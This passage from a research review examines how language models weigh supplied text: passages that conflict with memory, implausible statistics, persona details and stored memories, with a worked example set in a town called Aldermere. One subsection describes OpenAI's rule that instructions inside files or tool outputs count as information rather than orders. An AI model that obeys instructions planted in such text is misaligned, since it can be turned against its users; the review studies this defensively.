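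Canedo's first analysis shows how a difference in instructions can distort this kind of comparison. It compared the right facts under the strict instruction with no facts under a freer one, and the facts seemed to lower the score by 0.338 on four-step questions. When both conditions used the strict instruction, the facts clearly helped on questions of one to three steps and did no measurable harm on four-step questions. Canedo withdrew the original finding.

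The top row of the table has a similar problem. The strict instruction also required a fixed answer format, which the scoring program could read more easily. Depending on how the program handled free-form replies, the strict instruction appeared to lower the score by 0.045 or raise it by 0.039. These data therefore don't show whether the instruction makes answers worse when the facts are right.

### When the instruction is to ignore the text

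Some tasks should draw on the source very little. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, kept the conflict between passage and memory the same and changed what the model had to do with it. They first identified what each model believed, for example that boulders made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. They then supplied a passage that agreed with this belief, contradicted it plausibly (the pull of Mars's gravity made the grooves), or contradicted it absurdly (aliens made them at a dance party). There were five tasks:

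- copying the sentence that answers the question
- answering only from the passage
- ignoring the passage and answering from the model's own belief
- combining the passage with the model's own knowledge
- answering from two passages that disagree.

Conflict made little difference to copying, which fits the earlier finding that models write out doubtful Czech and Slovak facts almost as faithfully as true ones. Conflict mattered much more in the other tasks. When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with the absurd passage than with the agreeing one. Sun and colleagues report that when it had to ignore the passage, it gave its own earlier answer in 89.2 per cent of cases with an agreeing passage, 71.8 per cent with an absurd one and 33.7 per cent with a plausible one.

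More forceful wording helped only a little. Mistral 7B kept to its own belief against a plausible passage in 18.5 per cent of cases when the prompt used the word "try" and 23.1 per cent when it used "MUST". Across all the tasks, OLMo2 7B did considerably worse with the forceful wording.

Adding an explanation to the plausible passage raised Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy from 70.2 to 85.5 per cent when the model had to use only the passage, but lowered it from 25.7 to 4.1 per cent when the model had to ignore the passage.

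Some of this apparent failure to follow the instruction may be reasonable. The questions came from collections of questions with two or more defensible answers. One asks for the most common occupation in Kodimunai, where one source mentions fishing and another mentions computing, medicine and trade. Reading the second source may have changed the model's answer, so "your own belief" is ambiguous. But the prompt also told the model to ignore everything it had received, and a plausible passage clearly made that harder.

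Models also tended to pick one answer when they should have reported a disagreement. When two passages plausibly contradicted each other, the four smallest open models selected exactly the right pair of answers in at most 1.3 per cent of cases, although the prompt invited them to list every correct choice.

### Sources that sound rigorous

Documents don't need a heading to look like evidence. A description of a method or a precise statistic can have the same effect. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026), two researchers at Amazon, tested whether models check such details. Six models read a workplace message thread in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of customer retention, advertising returns or the prevalence of a disease. The researchers varied how one source supported its estimate and calculated that source's weight in the model's answer:

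$$w = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the source's figure and $c$ is the average of the other figures. A weight of 0 means the estimate equals that average, and a weight of 1 means it equals the source's figure.

In one thread, an analyst put customer retention at 49 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.97 to 49.03, while the other sources put it at about 82 per cent. With a sample of 2,400 customers, the analyst's interval should have been about four percentage points wide, not 0.06. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval was "suspicious" but still estimated retention at about 52 to 55 per cent. The midpoint of that estimate gives the analyst's figure a weight of (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82), or 0.86.

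A bare claim and a claim with technical jargon from the wrong field both had almost no influence when the source disagreed with all the others. A claim backed by a suitable method had nearly as much influence with impossible statistics as with valid ones. The table gives these weights, averaged over the three subjects. It also gives the weights when the prompt included a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for.

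| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

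Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics in isolation but don't use this ability when they combine sources. The three subjects support this to different degrees. In the advertising case, models had little of this ability to use, since they found the specific flaw only 0 to 23 per cent of the time even when they reviewed the claim alone.

In the retention case, all six found it at least 95 per cent of the time. There, the analyst accounted for 60 per cent of the sources' total influence on Claude Opus, both with impossible statistics and with none. Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. By the researchers' own standard, a rational reader should respond this way.

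The disease case is the best evidence for their conclusion. Claude Opus found the flaw in 96 per cent of isolated reviews and Claude Sonnet in 97 per cent, yet in the thread the source had slightly more influence with the impossible statistic than with the valid one.

Their conclusion that the checklist produces only "blanket skepticism" also seems too harsh. The checklist did reduce the weight that three of the models gave to valid statistics. But the gap in weight between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six, from 0.01 to 0.22 for Claude Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4. An instruction can help a model tell good evidence from bad, at least when its writer already knows which errors to look for, but few people who attach a file to a request know that.

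The study also gives the researcher in Aldermere a reason to keep the cited source constant. If the original sentence attributes the river level to a calibrated gauge, the corrupted one should too. Otherwise some of the central shift will come from the loss of a credible source.

### What developers intend

Developers publish rules on how their models should treat supplied text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the behaviour the company wants from its models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the core of the spec is a "chain of command", which gives each instruction a level of authority so that a model can decide which to follow when two conflict.

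*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version of the spec from May 2024, quotes a passage on untrusted material. According to that passage, models should by default treat quoted text, attached files and the outputs of tools such as web search as untrusted, and any instructions inside them "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions to follow".

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an October 2025 update to its rules that lets a model sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

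The Model Spec also describes a label, "untrusted_text", for blocks of material that the model should treat as data. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Regarding the “untrusted_text blocks” Described in the Model Spec*, a user reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to follow instructions inside such a block. The label is meant to have this kind of effect, but this is only one person's trial of an old model.

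Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models. It sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for them. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, mentions supplementary guidelines on specific matters such as connecting Claude to other tools. Anthropic has also suggested guidelines on how to weigh search results of differing reliability. That is close to the problem in the message threads, but the Claude models in that study came out before the constitution, so their results can't show whether the constitution helps.

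OpenAI's rule about untrusted text covers which text may give a model orders, but not how much a model should believe. "Reference: The answer is (A)" contains no order, so a model that accepts it has not broken the rule. Even the 95.6 per cent result under "Instruction:" is not a clear breach, because the sentence came directly before the question and could pass for the user's own words. To test the rule, a researcher would have to put the same sentence in an attached file or a tool output.

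When the prompt told GPT-5.2 to ignore a plausible passage, the model still failed to give its own earlier answer about two times in three. This is the clearest conflict between intended and actual behaviour, because an explicit instruction in the prompt should outrank anything in a supplied passage.

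## Do persona details and stored memories shape what a model writes?

Many requests have no single right answer, so it is harder to say which of the details a model is given should affect its output. For example, a games company may give a model the biography of a character to play, and a chat service may add notes about the user from earlier conversations.

Suppose a model's context says that a flood ruined the family shop of Ruth, a retired ferry pilot in Aldermere, when she was nine. If the model writes her speech about the flood wall, the childhood flood should probably make the speech more urgent. If she asks how high the wall needs to be, the flood is a reason to answer tactfully, but it has no bearing on the height. Because the same fact can be central to the tone and peripheral to the recommendation, a researcher has to decide which parts of an output each fact should affect, instead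 of labeling the fact central or peripheral overall.

*PersonaFactory* (2026) describes one way to keep these parts separate. The system rewrites users' messages to fit invented personas. Its evaluation varies one attribute at a time, such as age or occupation, and scores the style of the rewritten message separately from whether it keeps the user's intent. A teenager and a pensioner may describe a faulty computer script in different words, but both should still ask for help with it.

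### Details about a character

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested relevant and irrelevant persona details by adding one at a time to the prompts of nine open models, which then answered 27 sets of questions with checkable answers. Relevant details had small average effects. Each extra level of education raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and each step towards a narrower specialism raised it by 0.8. An irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case.

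These figures aren't directly comparable, because one is an average and the other is a worst case. The researchers scored irrelevant details by the worst of 12 names or six colours, and the lowest of 12 results will usually fall below the baseline even if names make no difference. But irrelevant details also lowered accuracy on average, so the effect isn't just a product of the scoring. It is also debatable whether education should matter, since someone who asks an "uneducated" character for a sum may still want the right answer.

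Only Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, came close to corrupting a persona. They replaced one value with another, such as a high tolerance of risk with a low one, and had the model choose between two answers, A and B. For the two values $v_1$ and $v_2$, the effect is

$$d = \log\frac{p(A \mid v_1)}{p(B \mid v_1)} - \log\frac{p(A \mid v_2)}{p(B \mid v_2)}$$

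The researchers measured this for 57 attributes, each in a short prompt that contained little else about the person. When they then put trait statements into full character profiles, the effect shrank to between 2 and 10 per cent of its original size in models trained only to continue text. If a trait by itself moves an even choice to 73 per cent in favour of A, a tenth of that effect would move it only to about 52 per cent.

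A detail that matters in a one-line description can therefore have almost no effect in a biography. This may be because the rest of the profile already points to an answer, or because the model gives less weight to one line in a long text. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it used small models that only had to choose a letter.

Zhou and colleagues also found that models that react more to personas are not necessarily more realistic. In six of eight comparisons of model versions against US survey data, the version that reacted more predicted people's answers worse. Adjusting the models' overall confidence removed most of this disadvantage, but other errors remained. The models got the direction of differences between social groups right only 57 to 70 per cent of the time, whereas two halves of the human sample agreed 95 per cent of the time. If changing a persona's age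 or sex shifts a model's answers a lot, the shift may therefore be in the wrong direction.

### A synthetic childhood

*MemoryForge* (Tang and Guo, 2026) gave characters memories instead of a list of traits. The system starts from a short description, such as "a 35-year-old scientist in New York", and writes a life history to fit it. For the scientist, it wrote eight summaries of periods in her life, 18 memories of recurring activities, such as doing homework at the kitchen table, and three detailed scenes, including one in which a journal accepts her research. When someone asks the character a question, the system retrieves the memories that seem relevant.

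Two other models rated the characters' answers from 1 to 5. When GPT-5.4 Mini played the characters, the average rating rose from 4.14 with only the short description to 4.61 with the memories. The rating for manner of speech rose most, from 2.27 to 4.26.

Tang and Guo then removed one level of memory at a time and tested 50 characters on 2,500 questions. Removing the detailed scenes worsened the characters' choice of actions, speech and stated reasons the most. Removing the summaries of life periods mainly made the characters less consistent. Removing the recurring activities had a more moderate effect.

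The memories clearly made a difference, but the ratings measure how convincing an answer is, not whether it follows from a particular past. Equally vivid scenes from a different life might have earned the same score. The average rating barely changed when a different model wrote the memories, even though the two models presumably invented different lives.

The sample answers give another reason for doubt. One character is a divorced truck driver from Texas who has to describe a comedy show to his friends. With the synthetic memories, he says that every line "landed like a hammer on a fence post", which Tang and Guo cite as a sign of his rural background. But a rival method, which gave him a separately written life story, produced the same simile, so it more likely came from the model's general idea of a Texan truck driver. A better test would contradict that idea by replacing his Texan memories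 with memories of a childhood in Boston. If he still used the simile, the model would be relying on the stereotype.

### Claims that no fact supports

Models also rely on stereotypes when they write about real users. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users. A user might be a software engineer who went rock climbing at the weekend and whose cat knocked over a coffee. The models then did six writing tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 sorted 143,616 claims about the users into four groups:

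- restatements of a supplied fact
- reasonable inferences one step from a fact
- stereotypes based on the person's job or social group
- inventions with no basis in the facts.

The last two groups made up 41.6 per cent of claims on average, and between 35 and 49 per cent for every model. Their share was 27 per cent when the models chose a birthday present and 58 per cent when they described the user's home.

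The request itself causes some of these errors. Nobody can describe a stranger's flat from three facts about work, climbing and a cat, so a model must invent something or decline. These inventions count as errors even when the task requires them. The models made far fewer errors when asked only to list what they could infer, with error rates of 0.7 to 4.6 per cent.

A supplied fact can affect a claim without supporting it, the reverse of the "Berlin" citation. A model that gives the engineer a "modern, functional" home has used the user's job, but the job isn't evidence for that description. If the job were changed to florist, the description would probably change too, while "warm lighting" and "a few plants" might appear for any user. The study didn't change any facts, so it can't show how often this happens.

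A model that stores such a guess may keep it despite later evidence against it. In a pilot with two invented users, the models updated a set of notes over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes grew from about 18 inferred details to 125. The researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. However, the models had been instructed to preserve earlier notes, so this is weak evidence about ordinary chat services.

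### True memories that distort an answer

Even an accurate memory can have too much influence on a model's answer. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is a cardiologist. If she asks about a new guideline, the model can use technical terms and skip the introduction. But if she prefers treatment A for a patient whose test results favour treatment B, her profession is no reason to recommend A.

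Ning and colleagues tested the effect of stored memories with 75 requests, each answered once with a memory and once without. The memories were true and concerned the same subject as the request, but the correct answer didn't depend on them. The researchers call them "relevant", though in this report's terms they were peripheral. Adding them lowered accuracy from 96.0 to 77.3 per cent. Of the 72 answers that were correct without a memory, 14 became wrong with one, and all 14 moved towards what the memory suggested.

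That shared direction makes random variation an unlikely explanation. The error rate is less informative because the researchers selected the requests by hand and rewrote some to isolate the problem.

Their remedy has the model work out, before it answers, which conclusions each memory can support. On a larger benchmark, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy from 85.8 to 89.0 per cent with one memory system. But its accuracy on requests that called for personalisation fell from 79.7 to 70.7 per cent, because the remedy made it ignore some memories it should have used. A weaker model, Qwen3 8B, improved on both measures, probably because it had used memories so poorly before.

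### Helpful, neutral and harmful memories

In *ConMem*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects before a system stores a memory. In their example, a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the system wrongly notes that the user is vegetarian. Three weeks later, the user wants a steakhouse for a birthday dinner, and the system refuses to suggest one.

For each possible memory, ConMem writes three future requests. The memory should help with the first, make no difference to the second, and risk misleading the model on the third, for example because the request concerns someone else. A model answers each request with and without the memory. One judge picks the better answer without knowing which one used the memory, and another checks whether the memory caused the difference. The effect is helpful if the memory improved the answer, harmful if it worsened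 it, and neutral if it changed nothing important or the answers were equally good.

The system turns these results into three scores, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, and averages them:

$$\mathrm{CMTE} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + c_3}{3}$$

A memory gains 1 point for helping with the relevant request, loses 0.5 for intruding on the irrelevant one, and loses 1.5 for misleading the model on the risky one. A memory that helps with the first request, doesn't intrude on the second and misleads the model on the third averages (1 + 0 − 1.5) / 3, or about −0.17, and the system discards it.

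ConMem agreed with users' own decisions on 75.2 per cent of 1,079 memories, only three percentage points more than if it had stored every memory (72.2 per cent). It kept 89 per cent of the memories that users wanted to store but rejected only 39 per cent of those they didn't. It did worst on memories that users objected to because the system would apply them in the wrong context, rejecting 4 of 31. Users may also refuse a memory for reasons that never show up in an answer, such as privacy.

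The most useful result for the test in Aldermere is that agreement with users fell to 55.1 per cent without the judge that checks whether the memory caused the difference. Without this check, ConMem counted ordinary variation between answers as a helpful or harmful effect of the memory. Rerunning the request without the memory would have measured that variation directly.

ConMem compares relevant and irrelevant cases by keeping the memory fixed and changing the request, whereas the Aldermere test uses the same request and changes the facts.

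### Long conversations and long reading

A long context can also change the opinions a model states, even when it contains nothing about a character or user. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, GPT-5 debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model. After ten rounds, it had changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases, or 72.7 per cent when the other model used a set persuasion technique, such as presenting facts. For the safety questions, the researchers had selected requests on which the models already disagreed, which left GPT-5 plenty of room to change its position.

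Reading political writing had a smaller effect. After reading up to 80,000 words of it, Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2 per cent of survey questions, and the other five models changed theirs on 6.7 to 18.4 per cent.

The researchers also gave the models tasks in which an action implied an opinion, such as choosing a vegan restaurant. The models' actions often changed too, but not always at the same rate as their stated opinions. After debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated position in 24.9 per cent of cases and its actions in 40.0 per cent. Measuring only its stated position would have missed some of the effect.

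In the same study, the researchers tried to find out which sentences caused the changes by masking the 10 to 200 sentences most similar to a survey topic. Grok 4 still changed its position in 83 to 90 per cent of cases on a small set of conservative texts. The researchers conclude that a text's broader framing matters more than particular information. This is plausible, but each percentage comes from only about 30 combinations of text and topic. A book can also make the same argument in many places, so corrupting one fact could have almost no effect even if the whole book changed the model's answer.

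### Which studies contradict a fact?

Of the studies in this section, only Zhou and colleagues replaced a supplied detail with an incompatible one.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Contradicts a supplied fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Replaced one value of a persona attribute | Yes |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Added one relevant or irrelevant detail | No |
| *PersonaFactory* | Added one persona attribute | No |
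| Tang and Guo | Removed one level of memories | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Edited nothing; compared claims with the supplied facts | No |
| Ning and colleagues | Added accurate memories | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Added one memory and varied the request | No |
| *Accumulating Context* | Added a conversation or long text; masked some sentences | No |

Zhou and colleagues measured a choice between two letters, so none of these studies compares how contradicting a central detail and contradicting a peripheral one affect open-ended writing.

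### The full test on Ruth

To run that comparison, a researcher could ask for Ruth's speech to the council and edit two events from her childhood. In one version, a fire instead of a flood ruined the family's shop. In another, she won a school prize for singing instead of drawing. Each edit changes one word, and the two events happened about equally long ago. The researcher would then follow the same procedure as with the river level and the town hall.

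Before generating any speeches, she should write down what each edit ought to change. Replacing the flood should remove Ruth's personal experience of flooding from her reasons and perhaps make her speech less urgent. It need not change her support for the wall, since many people without flooded shops want one. Replacing the prize should change none of these. A judge can then answer a separate question about each part of the speech.

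Suppose Ruth supports the wall in all ten speeches from every version. She mentions her own flood experience in nine of the original speeches, one after the fire edit, and nine after the singing edit. The contrast is then 80 percentage points for her reasons and zero for her position. The researcher had no reason to expect her position to change, so the zero is not a failure.

She should then keep the same two edits and ask how high the wall should be, a question to which both details are peripheral. If the recommended height falls when she changes the flood to a fire, Ruth's past has influenced the model's answer to an engineering question.

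The researcher should check the rest of the biography for other traces of the flood, such as a lifelong fear of the river. She should also try both a short description and a full biography, since a detail may have much less influence in the longer one. Ruth's job also complicates the test, because a model may write flood stories for any retired ferry pilot. If Ruth still describes losing the shop to a flood after the edit, the model has probably followed that pattern instead of her biography.

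## What can the test not show?

Suppose the researcher lowers Aldermere's river level from 5.2 to 3.1 metres and the advice hardly changes. The model may have ignored the river level, relied on another sentence about the flood, drawn on its training, or given the new level little weight because it didn't fit the rest of the file. A large change is ambiguous too, because the wording or position of the edit may have caused it, rather than the fact itself. Extra runs can rule out many of these explanations, but not all.

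### When the advice hardly changes

A file often supports the same fact in several places. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) measured the effect of this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models. GPT-4o answered 91.5 per cent of a set of science questions correctly when each came with a supporting passage. Replacing every sentence of the passage with a conflicting one reduced this to 67.5 per cent. But when the researchers kept the original sentences and added contradictions of half of them, the model still scored 90.5 per cent. If Aldermere's file still mentions the 40 flooded houses, the new river level may have just as little effect.

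A researcher who has changed every statement of a fact should still check the edited text. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) replaced an answer wherever it occurred in the supporting passages, including their titles. Another model then answered the question from each version, and they kept a pair only if the model gave the old answer from the original and the new answer from the edited text. Of 1,616 edited pairs, 1,100 passed. Some of the others may have failed because the question was too hard for the checking model. The researchers warn that the edited text in a pair that passes can still hint at the old answer, for example through a translation or an unchanged fact.

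The researcher can run the request without the file to find out whether the model already knew the answer. Fasolino did this in the experiment with swapped names and numbers. The model answered 83.7 per cent of the questions correctly with no documents and 77.6 per cent with accurate ones. The questions were about famous subjects such as the Eiffel Tower, so an answer that stayed the same when the documents were corrupted could easily have come from memory.

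A model that can answer from memory doesn't always do so. When Fasolino supplied true passages on unrelated subjects and told the model to use only those, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. The run without documents therefore identifies questions on which a small shift is ambiguous, but it can't show where the answer came from.

It is harder to tell whether a model detected a contradiction and discounted the false fact. In 57.6 per cent of Fasolino's answers that repeated a false name or number, the model also declined to commit to an answer. A program would class these answers as rejections of the false fact if it counted refusals, but as acceptances if it counted repetitions. Reading the outputs can resolve such cases. But if a model silently discounts a fact, its output may look the same as if it had never used the fact, and the conflict may not appear in its written reasoning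 either.

### Did the edit take place?

Fasolino's experiment also shows how an automatic edit can fail without anyone noticing. The script was set to corrupt one, two or three of the passages supplied with each question. When it was set to corrupt all three, it did so in only 6 per cent of runs with number swaps, 29 per cent with name swaps and 37 per cent with negations. Many passages contained no number to swap, or no name on the script's list, and in 418 of 1,323 runs the script changed nothing.

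The result was much clearer when the runs were sorted by how many passages had actually been changed. The table shows how often a model that had answered correctly from the clean passages no longer did so.

| Passages actually changed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 35.7% |
| 2 | 54.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% |

Fasolino ranked the three kinds of edit by how much harm they did, but later withdrew the ranking because the script had applied them at different rates.

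The same fault could shrink the relevance contrast. In the Aldermere example, the average shift was 0.31 for the river, 0.10 for the town hall and 0.08 for unedited reruns. If a third of the central edits in a larger study failed, the average central shift would be about (⅔ × 0.31) + (⅓ × 0.08) = 0.23. The contrast would then fall from 0.21 to 0.13, even though the model's behavior had not changed.

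The opposite mistake is also possible. In the first version of Fasolino's experiment, a rounding rule always selected at least one passage to corrupt, so the published baseline "without corruption" contained a corrupted passage. A reviewer noticed that the differences between supposedly identical runs were too one-sided to be chance. The later version checks that the two prompts match exactly before running the baseline.

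### When the advice changes a lot

Li and colleagues used a paraphrase control to separate the effect of a new fact from that of new wording. Their models had first written out their reasoning about a question, and the researchers then replaced the correct answer in that reasoning with the title of an irrelevant document. They calculated

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{share of answers broken by the edit} - \text{share broken by a paraphrase}$$

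where an answer is "broken" if it was right before the change and wrong after it. For Qwen3 14B, the edit broke 50.7 per cent of answers on one set of questions, and the selectivity was 49.8 points. Rewording therefore explained almost none of the effect.

A similar subtraction removed much more of the effect in the earlier experiment on meeting summaries. That experiment measured the likelihood of a fixed text rather than whether a short answer was right, so how much the paraphrase control matters depends partly on what the researcher measures.

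The control works only if the paraphrase keeps the facts. Li and colleagues accepted a paraphrase only if it preserved the names and numbers in the original. Most paraphrases of Qwen3 32B's reasoning failed this check, so only 118 of 1,014 cases on the same set of questions were usable.

A control can itself harm a model's performance. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) reworded a model's earlier reasoning to test whether new wording alone would shorten its later reasoning. Successful runs fell from 68 to 59 out of 69, so the rewording had changed more than the style.

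A paraphrase can also be too close to the original. According to *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), a model asked to paraphrase a question will repeat it almost word for word unless told otherwise, and the comparison then measures nothing. The model in that study was therefore told to reuse as little of the wording as possible. The researcher in Aldermere should check that her paraphrase keeps every fact and changes about as much text as the corruption does.

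### When the file states the conclusion

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) identifies a confound in a common test of written reasoning. The test gives a model a maths problem and a correct worked solution, then corrupts part of the solution and checks whether the model's answer changes. When Garcia corrupted the last third of each solution, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 97 to 21 per cent. Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower accuracy, so the model seemed to depend on the final steps.

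But the solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". After Garcia removed that line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96 to 92 per cent, a loss of 4 points instead of 76. The exact ratio between the losses is unstable because the smaller one is a net 12 questions out of 300, but the difference is large.

In another experiment, which varied the working and the final line separately, the same model mostly copied the answer stated in the final line. It was correct 95 per cent of the time when only the working was wrong, and 40 per cent of the time when only the final line was wrong.

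The answer's position also mattered. Qwen 2.5 7B followed a wrong answer in 59 per cent of cases when it came at the end of the solution, but in only 2 per cent when Garcia moved it to a heading above the question. Larger models followed wrong answers less often, with Qwen 2.5 32B following a wrong final line only 1 per cent of the time.

Filler that looks harmless can distort such a test. In one version, when Garcia replaced the final line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen 2.5 7B gave answers with the wrong sign in 94 of 100 cases.

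Supplied facts can have the same problem. Suppose Aldermere's file ends with an engineer's conclusion that the town needs a flood wall. Contradicting that conclusion could cause a large shift even if the model doesn't use the river level, and changing the river level could have little effect because the conclusion is still there. The exam articles described earlier have this problem too, because they stated the correct answer. The researcher should repeat the test without the engineer's conclusion. She should also vary where the central and peripheral facts appear, so that she doesn't mistake the effect of a fact's position for the effect of its relevance.

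A model's own earlier advice can also act as a stated conclusion. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, models reasoned from one version of the evidence and then received a second version that contradicted it. On one set of questions, gpt-oss-20b followed the current evidence in 24 per cent of cases when it continued from its old reasoning, and in 78 per cent when the researchers put the same reasoning and evidence into a new request.

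When the old reasoning agreed with the evidence, deleting it lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in both set-ups, so a deletion test would not have detected the difference. Part of the difference came from the order of the text. For Gemma 4 E4B, putting the evidence before the reasoning instead of after it lowered the rate in the new request by 36 points. Each version of Aldermere's file therefore needs a new conversation, with the same instructions in the same order.

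### Relevant facts that leave the answer unchanged

The test assumes that the researcher can recognise a central fact. A fact's similarity to the request is a poor guide to whether it is central, but even a perfect judgement of relevance may not be enough. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) presents decision problems that contain true, relevant facts in favour of the wrong option. In one, a hospital must choose a scanner supplier on price, electrical safety and speed of repairs, weighted equally. Each favourable fact adds a point to a supplier's score and each unfavourable one subtracts a point.

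Ostrava Clinical is the best choice with 2 points, while Hallum Diagnostics and a third supplier have none. Eight of the twelve facts are relevant. The table shows what should happen if a researcher contradicts some of them.

| Fact contradicted | Ostrava | Hallum | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | Ostrava |
| Hallum passed every safety inspection | 2 | −2 | Ostrava |
| Ostrava's engineers arrive within four hours | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
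| Hallum took nine days to answer urgent callouts | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Both of the facts about repairs | 0 | 2 | Hallum |

Contradicting any one of the eight relevant facts either leaves Ostrava ahead or produces a tie, so a model that still recommends Ostrava after a single edit may be using the evidence correctly. To tell whether it is, the researcher needs to work out the right response to each version before running the model, and she may need to contradict facts in pairs.

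Imel and colleagues studied a related mistake. Four participants discussed each problem, and the researchers shortened the discussion before another model made the decision. In one setup, every participant knew the misleading facts but only one knew each helpful fact. Selecting facts with a perfect relevance filter scored 23 to 31 points lower than keeping the rarest facts first, because the filter kept more of the misleading facts.

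The rarest facts happened to be the helpful ones in that arrangement, so this doesn't make rarity a better rule. Across all the arrangements, prioritising facts that the model rated as relevant worked better, scoring 72.6 per cent with Qwen2.5 7B compared with 64.0 for rarity alone.

### How large should the shift be?

A model that responds to evidence may still respond by the wrong amount. Bayes' rule gives the right amount when the relevant probabilities are known. If $H$ is a hypothesis and $E$ a piece of evidence, then

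$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

Suppose that 20 of every 100 towns like Aldermere will flood in the next 20 years, and that last spring the river rose above its banks in 8 of those 20 towns (40 per cent) and in 8 of the other 80 (10 per cent). A town whose river rose above its banks then has an 8 in 16 chance of a flood, or 50 per cent. Of the 84 towns whose river stayed within its banks, 12 will flood, so the chance is about 14 per cent.

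Changing the river level from 5.2 to 3.1 metres should therefore lower the estimate from 50 to 14 per cent. A model whose estimate falls from 95 to 5 per cent is more sensitive, but it overreacts. If the estimate rises from 14 to 50 per cent, it has changed by the right amount in the wrong direction. Semantic shift would rank the overreacting model highest and might not distinguish the rise from the correct fall.

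Changing the river level might not change the right recommendation, even if the level is central to the reasons for it. If a flood would cost ten times as much as a wall that prevents it, the wall is worth building whenever the chance of a flood is above 10 per cent. If both river levels put the chance above that, the council should build the wall in either case, though the advice should sound less urgent with the lower level.

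Kim and colleagues tested whether models follow the basic Bayesian principles that supporting evidence should raise the probability of a hypothesis, opposing evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. On the science questions, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence was 85 per cent without a passage, 94 per cent with a supporting one, 83 per cent with a conflicting one and 71 per cent with an irrelevant one. The irrelevant passage seems to have had a larger effect than the conflicting one.

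The comparison is hard to interpret because the model stated its confidence in whichever answer it gave. If a false passage leads a model to switch to a false answer, its confidence can stay high even though it has abandoned the original answer. This probably happened with the maths problems, where conflicting worked solutions raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74 to 93 per cent while its accuracy fell from 8 to 2 per cent. To test updating, a researcher should ask for the probability of the same statement each time, such as "Aldermere will flood within 20 years".

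She also needs to know the correct probability, which is possible for invented problems but rarely for real files. An expert can usually judge which way the advice should move, and perhaps which of two facts should matter more. With real files, the test can check the model against those judgements, but it can't show that the model gave a fact exactly the right weight.

### Could the researcher just ask the model?

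Asking the model whether its answer came from the file would take much less work. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how four models answer this question. A model might read "The capital of France is Paris", answer "Paris", and report that the answer came from the document. If the document was about snow melting on hills, the model would also answer "Paris" but report using its own knowledge.

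As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token to use later. The researchers changed these stored results after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. Removing the document or replacing it with another never changed the model's report of the source, although the model could quote the replacement. They then copied in the stored results for the question and answer from a run with a different document but the same question and answer, word for word. Every report then matched the run that supplied the results.

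The models' reports therefore depended on something stored while they were answering, not on rereading the document to work out a plausible source. But the reports could still be wrong. When the document gives Paris as the capital, the model may have answered from memory, as it did when the document was about snow, and the stored results may record only that a supporting document was present.

The study can't settle this, because it included only runs in which the model gave the report expected for that type of document. There is some evidence that the stored results also relate to actual use. Adjusting them while a model was answering sometimes changed whether it answered from the document or from memory, though the effect was weaker than on reports.

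A model's report of whether it used a document is easiest to check when the document is false. If the document falsely gives a country's capital as Tokyo and the model answers "Tokyo", the document clearly supplied the answer. But the researcher can already see this from the answer, and learns little more by asking the model. For now, researchers can use a model's reports to help choose which facts to corrupt, but they still have to corrupt those facts to test whether the model uses them.

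### Leaving out a necessary fact

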